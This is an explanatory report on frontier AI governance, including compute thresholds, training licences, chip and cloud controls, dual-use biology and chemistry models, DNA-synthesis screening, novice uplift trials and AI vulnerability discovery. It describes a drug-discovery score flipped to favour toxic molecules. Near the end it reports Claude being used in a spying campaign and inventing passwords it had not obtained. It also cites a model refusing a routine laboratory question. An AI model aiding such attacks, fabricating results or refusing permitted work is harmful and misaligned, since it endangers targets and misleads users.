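# Legal and institutional limits on who may train frontier AI models

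## Who trains frontier models, and where a government could step in

Limits on who may train frontier AI models are the legal and institutional rules a state uses to find out who is building the most capable AI systems, or to decide who may build them or which of them may reach the public. Some are in force, but many are only proposals. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, so older models drop out of the category as better ones appear. Governments are interested because a model that helps researchers find drugs or defend computer networks may also help someone make a weapon or break into those networks.

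*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 24 people from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, proposed safety standards for developers, registration and reporting, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which based developers' reporting duties on how much computation they used. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

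### How a frontier model is made

To train a frontier model, developers first connect tens of thousands of specialised AI chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), in a data centre so that they work on one problem together. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. It was the company's largest training run up to then, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

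Many smaller runs come before that final run. Engineers test ideas at reduced scale, generate artificial data to train on, and build models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went to the final runs of released models. They estimated the share at about 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. These figures measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the computation performed is probably somewhat higher.

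The final run begins with pre-training, in which the model receives a vast body of text and computer code and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that it would have predicted better. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as solving mathematical problems or writing software. A scoring procedure marks the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers to make successful behaviour more likely. Developers also use this later training to make the model refuse harmful requests.

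Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in all this. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which the law firm Cravath describes as a basic calculation between two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A rough estimate needs only four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of training

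A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations (FLOP) if it ran at 30% of its peak for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run before Astra, for Grok 4 by Elon Musk's company xAI, used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also found that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

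Training compute usually means the computation used in the final training run, excluding experiments. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop overall. Anderljung and colleagues suggested initially identifying frontier models by their very large training compute, because some safety duties have to apply before anyone can test what a model can do.

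Training produces a file of numbers called the weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it without the developer's help. One way to alter it is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of data to give it a speciality or change its behaviour. Fine-tuning usually needs a tiny fraction of the original compute. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their flagship models on servers under their control and sell access through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' own software send requests to the model. Developers of open-weight models instead let anyone download the weights.

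A company's staff use a finished model to write code and do research before customers see it. Internal work takes up much of the computing budget. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated from the share prospectus that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, compared with $2.4 billion for serving customers. A developer may then release the model in stages. According to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI opened the model to a limited set of organisations on the first day and promised it to paying subscribers and API customers over the following days.

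### Who trains at the frontier in late 2026

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, places OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead of other developers. It also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among American frontier developers, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among Chinese ones. New models arrive every few months. By mid-November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

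Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated the total computing capacity that five of the largest developers had for training, research and serving customers at the end of 2025. It expressed capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips (launched in 2022) that would provide it.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Main source of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
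| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | its parent, SpaceX |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either may have been ahead.

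The list is short largely because of cost. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) put the cost of the Astra run at $500 million to $1 billion, assuming 90 to 120 days of training at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. This is a rough press estimate, and a newcomer would have to pay for failed experiments as well. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, expects OpenAI's next model to need 400,000 GPUs, which on Infobae's arithmetic would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, so a 1.2-gigawatt site would cost about $46 billion.

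Few developers could pay such a sum at once, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the hardware they use. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the AI computing capacity it could track at the end of 2025. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes Amazon and Google as investors in Anthropic that also sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it.

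Epoch AI estimated that the five leading frontier developers together probably used under half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10% to 15%. Many other users use the rest.

### Four points of control and three kinds of rule

A state can act on the developer, the model, the cloud company or the chip.

The developer is the obvious party to regulate, since it has offices, managers and bank accounts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for national and international institutions, would require companies to notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their physical and computer security, and share the results of safety tests. It would also require reports of large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs. According to the paper, only a few companies could carry out such runs, and only once or twice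 a year, so a regulator would have few to examine.

Rules about the model apply to the weights once they exist. A government might test the model before release, restrict who gets access, or forbid the developer from sending the weights abroad.

A cloud company knows who rents large numbers of chips and for how long. The law can require it to verify a customer's identity (a know-your-customer check), report very large orders, or turn some customers away.

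A government can control the sale of chips and keep a register of where they go. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes building restrictions into the hardware, including a cap on the number of operations, a licence without which the chip will not run, and fixed limits on how chips connect to one another. These restrictions are called hardware-enabled mechanisms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives three reasons to focus on chips: large training runs use so much power that outsiders can detect them, a government can deny people advanced chips, and officials can count operations. Data and algorithms are much harder to detect, withhold or measure.

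At any of these points, a government can impose different kinds of requirements. A disclosure rule requires someone to report a fact, such as a planned training run or a serious accident, but lets the developer carry on. A licence to train is official permission that a developer must hold before starting a covered run. Release approval is permission to offer a finished model to others, and it does not restrict training. Anderljung and colleagues distinguished between these two kinds of permission in 2023, when they discussed licensing the deployment of frontier models "and potentially the development".

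A scheme can work as a licence to train even if its name does not suggest one. Under the 2025 proposal for national and international institutions, developers could get the newest chips only if they accepted oversight. A company that refused could not get enough chips for a frontier training run, so chip sellers would in effect enforce a licence.

### One developer, from first contract to release

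Suppose an American company, Marlowe Labs, plans the run in the calculation above, which uses 100,000 chips for 100 days. At $3 per chip-hour, it will pay $720 million.

Marlowe first signs a contract with a cloud company. If the law requires a know-your-customer check, the cloud company must find out who owns Marlowe and perhaps what it wants the chips for. A Chinese developer renting restricted American chips in a data centre outside China would also face export controls at this point. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on such rentals on 16 November 2026. If Marlowe bought its own chips instead, no cloud company would check it, and any reporting would fall to the chip seller.

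Marlowe spends the next six months running small experiments. If the law counted each run separately, none would reach a compute threshold (an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies), although together they may cost more than the final run. The cloud company knows more about the total than the regulator does because it bills Marlowe for the runs.

When Marlowe is ready for the final run, a disclosure rule would require it to notify the government, but it could still start on the planned day. If it needed a licence to train, it would have to apply and wait for a decision, and the government may refuse. Meanwhile, it would owe $7.2 million a day for the chips, whether or not it found other work for them. Hardware-enabled mechanisms could help enforce the licence by preventing the chips from working together on that scale without a valid code from the regulator.

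Once training ends, the weights sit on a server and Marlowe's engineers start using the model to write software and plan its successor. A state that only approves releases has no decision to make at this stage and may not know the model exists. A training licence could have set conditions for this period, such as protecting the weights from theft, and a disclosure rule could require Marlowe to report internal use.

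Release approval applies when Marlowe wants to sell access. Officials test the model and then allow the launch, limit it to certain customers or hold it back. If the officials turn out to be wrong, Marlowe can withdraw a model it offers only through an API, but it can't recall copies of weights it has published.

A second company downloads those weights and fine-tunes them over a weekend on a few dozen rented chips. It has done no large training run, so a licence requirement based on training compute does not apply to it, and its rental is too small for the cloud company to report. A government that objects to the result has to rely on rules about the altered model or how people use it.

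### Whether any country required a licence to train in December 2026

The United States had no licensing requirement for training frontier models. In his executive order on AI of 2 June 2026, President Trump wrote that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. Congress could still create one but had not done so. In late November Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, said that the federal proposals for mandatory rules were not yet law. The state laws he listed, in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut, deal with published safety plans, incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared state and foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones close to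 existing industry practice had passed.

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration approves model releases in practice, although the administration calls its framework voluntary. As evidence, the article cites the Commerce Department's use of export controls in June 2026 to take two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI's decision two weeks later to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Even if the article is right, neither company needed permission to train its models.

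The United Kingdom had no general AI statute in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. A backbench bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI was due to have its second reading (the first full debate on a bill) on 13 November. The bill lacked government support and, according to Mondaq, was unlikely to get much further.

It is less certain whether developers in the rest of the world need a licence to train models, but nothing suggests that they do. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, assess risks and keep documentation, but they do not need permission to train. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing for certain services open to the public, which is closer to release approval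 than to a training licence.

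## How models built for medicine and materials can help weapon makers

Models that predict which molecules would poison a patient let drug developers discard bad candidates early, but the same predictions would help someone looking for a poison. Models that design proteins, compose genomes or answer questions about laboratory work also have harmful uses. It is less clear how much these would help a weapon maker, because most of the evidence comes from computer studies and only one large randomised trial has had people do laboratory work.

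### Reversing the score in drug discovery

A generative model for drug discovery proposes molecules, and a scoring function gives each of them a number. The generator then shifts towards the kinds of molecules that scored well, and the cycle repeats many times. In simplified form:

score = predicted benefit − w × predicted toxicity

Here w is a positive number that sets how heavily toxicity counts against a molecule. If someone changes the minus sign to a plus, the generator moves towards toxic molecules. This takes no new training data, but any errors in the toxicity predictions remain.

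Staff at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, tested whether a drug-discovery model could design toxic molecules. They did so for a conference organised by the Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. Ekins's slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, describe it as a thought experiment that became a computational proof. *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (Suuberg, 2022) reports that the model generated about 40,000 candidate molecules in less than six hours. They included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the model predicted to be even more toxic.

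The team made none of these molecules and withheld the operational details. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, therefore concludes that the experiment proved how easily someone can redirect such a model, but not whether the new molecules were really poisonous. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper as a "wake-up call" for companies in the field. Von Csefalvay (2022), a sceptic, replied in *A different shade of grey* that the world already had more than enough chemical warfare agents. That is a good reason to doubt that weapon makers need new molecules, and they would still have to make any they wanted. The experiment still matters here because a small company did it in an afternoon with a model far from the frontier.

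### Designed proteins and genomes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines its shape and function. Protein-design models can propose a different chain that should fold into nearly the same shape as an existing protein. A drug company might use one to make a medicine more stable. The harm depends on which protein the user asks the model to redesign, so a user can misuse it without reversing a score.

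Genome language models learn to predict the next letter of DNA, much as a chat model learns to predict the next word. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, reported in 2025 that they had used two of these models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The team tested roughly 300 designs. Sixteen produced working viruses that killed their target bacterium, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

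Doctors hope to use bacteriophages, viruses that do not infect people, against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* mentions a Californian laboratory that claims to have already given a patient an AI-designed bacteriophage. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Brian Hie, one of the Stanford researchers, told the New York Times that newer versions of Evo can generate proteins that might help fight cancer but could also create new toxins. Evo's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data, but the weights of Evo 2 are public, so others could undo that precaution by training the model further.

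Specialised models like these are much smaller than general chat models. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per letter, its training took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Universities, non-profits and small companies can afford that. A rule that covered only the companies with the largest training runs would not apply to these smaller developers, so President Biden's 2023 order set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

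General chat models provide less detail about any one molecule than specialised models do, but they can explain a paper, plan a project and suggest why an experiment failed. Someone might also use a chat model to help them run a specialised tool that they would not otherwise understand.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A researcher who wants to make a designed protein or genome usually orders the corresponding DNA from a company. The company compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, who works for one of these suppliers, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that this screening rests largely on trust, and that a supplier that skips the checks may win the order.

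Comparing sequences works well when a dangerous order resembles a sequence already in the database. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested how screening performs when the resemblance is weaker. The Microsoft-led project used open-source models to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands went undetected. The researchers then worked with the systems' suppliers on a fix, and in a second trial the updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, as GlobalSpec reports.

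The team worked only on computers and did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have worked. Someone who wanted to exploit the remaining 3% would have to make and test them to find out. On the other hand, the variants all started from proteins that were already on a list. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it would be harder to predict which entirely new proteins might be dangerous.

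US rules were moving in that direction in late 2026. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote that under a federal standard starting on 13 October, suppliers would be expected to catch sequences by what they do, whether or not they resemble something on a list, although the government had not yet issued the promised guidance. On 5 November the White House published a new national policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen all but the shortest orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers with federal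 funding must also buy benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, from certified suppliers, and new machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The US policy on synthetic DNA does not cover privately funded laboratories or individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on one in *Science*, relays other reservations from experts. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but found some of its key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it applies only in the United States and does not cover the many machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would have the money to do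 so much so quickly.

A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening from gene synthesis providers generally, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that US conditions for market access could spread screening to foreign suppliers without a treaty. Screening works the same way whichever model produced the sequence and whoever trained it, so it also applies to sequences from small specialised models that a licence for frontier training would not cover.

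### Models for discovering materials

Materials models search for crystals much as drug-discovery models search for molecules. GNoME, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, predicts whether a proposed arrangement of atoms would be stable. It produced 2.2 million candidate crystals, and the company identified about 380,000 of them as the most stable. With Microsoft's MatterGen, the user instead specifies a property, such as stiffness or magnetism, and the model refines a random arrangement of atoms step by step into a crystal that should have that property.

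GNoME and MatterGen are dual-use in a broad sense, because better magnets, batteries and alloys are useful in weapons as well as in cars. However, both models deal with inorganic crystals, and the chemical warfare agents in the toxicity experiment were a different sort of substance. There seems to be no well-known equivalent of that experiment for either model, and there is little public evidence that either would help a weapon maker. This may be because the risk is small or because few people have looked for it. A predicted crystal, like a predicted toxic molecule, still has to be made before anyone can use it.

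### What chat models add for a beginner

Researchers define uplift as how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they would have without it. High scores on science tests are not enough to establish uplift. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while recent models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices who could consult chat models scored 28%, which was better than the experts but far below what the models could achieve alone.

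Specialists who test chatbots for AI companies have seen alarming answers. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that one chatbot explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and added steps he had not asked about. According to SFist, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Relman has the expertise to recognise a good answer, so his experience doesn't establish what a beginner could do with one.

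In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave beginners up to 13 hours for each computer-based task. Some could use chat models and others only the internet. Across eight sets of tasks, those with chat models were 4.16 times as accurate, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that both groups scored low, at about 5% without chat models and 17% with them. Dividing those rounded scores gives 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model.

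*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a laboratory on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic code. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

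Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of the three core tasks as the primary endpoint, the result by which they would judge the trial. The tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully (regular attenders only) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) |

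The difference on the primary endpoint was well within what chance would produce. The cell-growing result was statistically significant only among regular attenders, and the trial made so many comparisons that one such result could easily be luck. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chat models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62 (1 means no effect), so the data are compatible with chat models somewhat lowering beginners' success or more than doubling it.

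The trial also had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chat-model group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that, by the researchers' own calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with chat models did get further. The proportion who reached each step was higher in their group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, gives 16 of 17.) The trial therefore does not prove that chat models do not help, nor does it establish the factor of 1.4 as an uplift.

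Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chat model, and people who used the models more did not grow cells more successfully. One explanation is that beginners could not learn hand skills from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another. SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the chat models had often given wrong advice, including about which pieces of DNA to use. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This suggests that the result would be different today, but it does not show by how much, because no beginner has yet used the better advice in a laboratory trial.

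No newer randomised laboratory trial seems to have appeared by late 2026. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Their estimate is informed opinion, and a fivefold uplift is far above the range that Hong and colleagues found for 2025 models.

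### Developers' thresholds for biological and chemical risk

AI companies decide in advance which abilities would make them add safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, rates a model High if it could give people with basic training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and Critical if it could enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions during 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. That is a much weaker finding than measuring such help would be, and the companies described these steps as precautionary.

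The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test in which Beam's developer gave a small number of novices five hours to plan how to recreate a known dangerous virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Nobody did any laboratory work. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was an outlier. The developer concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. Comparing the two models cannot support that conclusion, because both might help a great deal compared with having neither. The comparison can at most suggest that releasing Beam would add little to what people can already download, and the small sample makes it weak evidence even for that.

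Safeguards also hinder legitimate work. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes asking several models a routine question about preparing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Anthropic's slightly older Opus 5 answered, as did the four leading open-weight models, and the expert who graded the answers gave two of the open-weight models a higher mark than Opus 5. The comparison used only one question and one grader, but a user who is refused can go to an open-weight model, which limits what a single company can achieve by being cautious.

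### Whether laboratory skill is the real obstacle

Many biologists think the debate puts too much weight on information. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that protocols have been published for decades and the hard part is carrying them out. Even moving small amounts of liquid accurately takes practice, and people learn it by failing repeatedly next to someone experienced. In a companion essay, *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera adds that weapon makers also need facilities and materials, and that a long series of steps must all succeed. If there are seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, all seven will succeed less than 1% of the time.

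The arithmetic is right, but its implications depend on how many steps a model improves. If a model made one of the seven steps certain to succeed, the overall chance would only double, from about 0.8% to 1.6%. If it multiplied the chance of success at every step by 1.4, from 50% to 70%, the overall chance would rise about tenfold, to about 8%. Olvera expects models to help with the early steps but little with the physical ones, which would keep the overall chance low. The laboratory trial does not show which case is right, because its interval for a typical task is consistent with no effect. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project.

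Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, answer that the simplest route to causing harm needs only basic laboratory skills. In the trial, more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which gives this view some support. Hong and colleagues had expected that task to be difficult for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor. But assembling DNA and producing a virus proved much harder than expected, which supports Olvera.

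Automation may reduce the need for laboratory skill. According to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*, OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. Few people have access to such a laboratory, and its operator can check customers' requests, much as a DNA supplier does. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent has started a weapons project of its own or obtained biological materials for one.

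The objection is strongest for complete beginners, the people Hong and colleagues studied. Someone with university training in biology already has some of the manual skill, can ask more precise questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that such people may gain more from chat models than novices do. But there are far fewer of them, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that people who want to carry out an attack rarely have the expertise. The laboratory trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant experience, so it provides no estimate for this group.

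## How models that defend computer systems can also attack them

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do what its makers meant to prevent, such as reading another user's files. Whoever finds one can write a patch, which removes the mistake, or an exploit, which uses it to break in. Both begin with reading the code, noticing the mistake and confirming that an outsider can reach it. A model that does this well helps both defenders and attackers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason the company's publicly available models block most cybersecurity work.

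The evidence is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, because a tester can check an exploit by running it against a copy of the program. Defenders can also remove the weakness, at least for customers who install the patch.

An attacker who discovers a software flaw can use it to break into a customer's systems until the customer installs the patch. Health-care organisations take 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to an official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Suppose AI cut the time an attacker needs to discover a flaw from 300 days to 30, with both the attacker's time and the patching time counted from the day the software maker learns of it. A health-care organisation that patches in 491 days would then be exposed for 461 days instead of 191, and a company that patches in 75 days would be exposed for 45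 days instead of none.

Defenders who get a new model before attackers do can use the head start to patch flaws. The cost of finding each flaw also matters, because a defender has to search all of its code, while an attacker may need only one usable mistake.

### What models have found for defenders

The US military's research agency, DARPA, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. For the final, the organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA staff, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes per patch on average. They also found 18 real flaws, which are better evidence of their ability because planted flaws may be easier to spot than ones that programmers have missed for years.

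The systems patched 11 of those real flaws, all in Java programs. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, they patched none of the six in C, a language common in operating systems. Computing and model use cost $359,000 in total, or about $152 per successful task. (In the presentation, the systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. DARPA's results announcement gives 86% and 68%, which would fit the same counts if there were 63 planted flaws instead of 70.) In a follow-up that ended in March 2026, the finalists found another 83 vulnerabilities in real software, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

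Google's AI agent Big Sleep looks for flaws in widely used programs. In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a common database program, that attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. Google said the discovery came in time to stop them.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is much larger. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public, and gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). One early search found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and dozens of other flaws. Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026) reports that the search's 1,000 runs cost less than $20,000 in total. If "dozens" means at least 24, the average cost per flaw was less than about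 $830, not counting the time people spent checking the findings.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. By the end of July the partners had counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all severities, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). That count came from only 33 organisations, so the true total is probably higher. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that they and Anthropic had released just over 9,300 patches by October, about 7% of the number of flaws found.

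### Why most of the flaws stayed open

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. By late May the model had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People checked 1,752 of these serious ones and confirmed 1,587 as real, but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 1,094. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

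Before reporting a flaw, someone has to reproduce it, judge its severity and check that nobody has already fixed it. The maintainer then has to write and test a patch, which took two weeks on average for serious flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The May figures also came early in the 90 days that finders customarily give developers before publishing a flaw, so Anthropic expected many more patches to follow.

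VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Over the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had received 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine.

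VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, and its figures omit code that Glasswing partners own and repair themselves. The ledger also seems to miss some other fixes. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that it listed 202 fixes in September, while Anthropic's own dashboard gave 421. But even double the ledger's count would be a tiny proportion of the findings. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. By then the project had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in open-source code, and people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

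Companies that maintain their own products can fix flaws faster. When an unreleased Claude model found flaws in Google's Chrome browser, Google assigned tracking numbers to 62 of them and patched them all, according to Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*. The model had also combined several flaws into working exploits, one of which could start a program on a Mac as soon as its user opened a malicious web page.

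### What models can do in an attack

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. According to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing aims to reshape IT cybersecurity*, the company called it the first reported cyberattack in which AI gathered sensitive information with limited human help. Claude also made things up, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which published few technical details that others could check.

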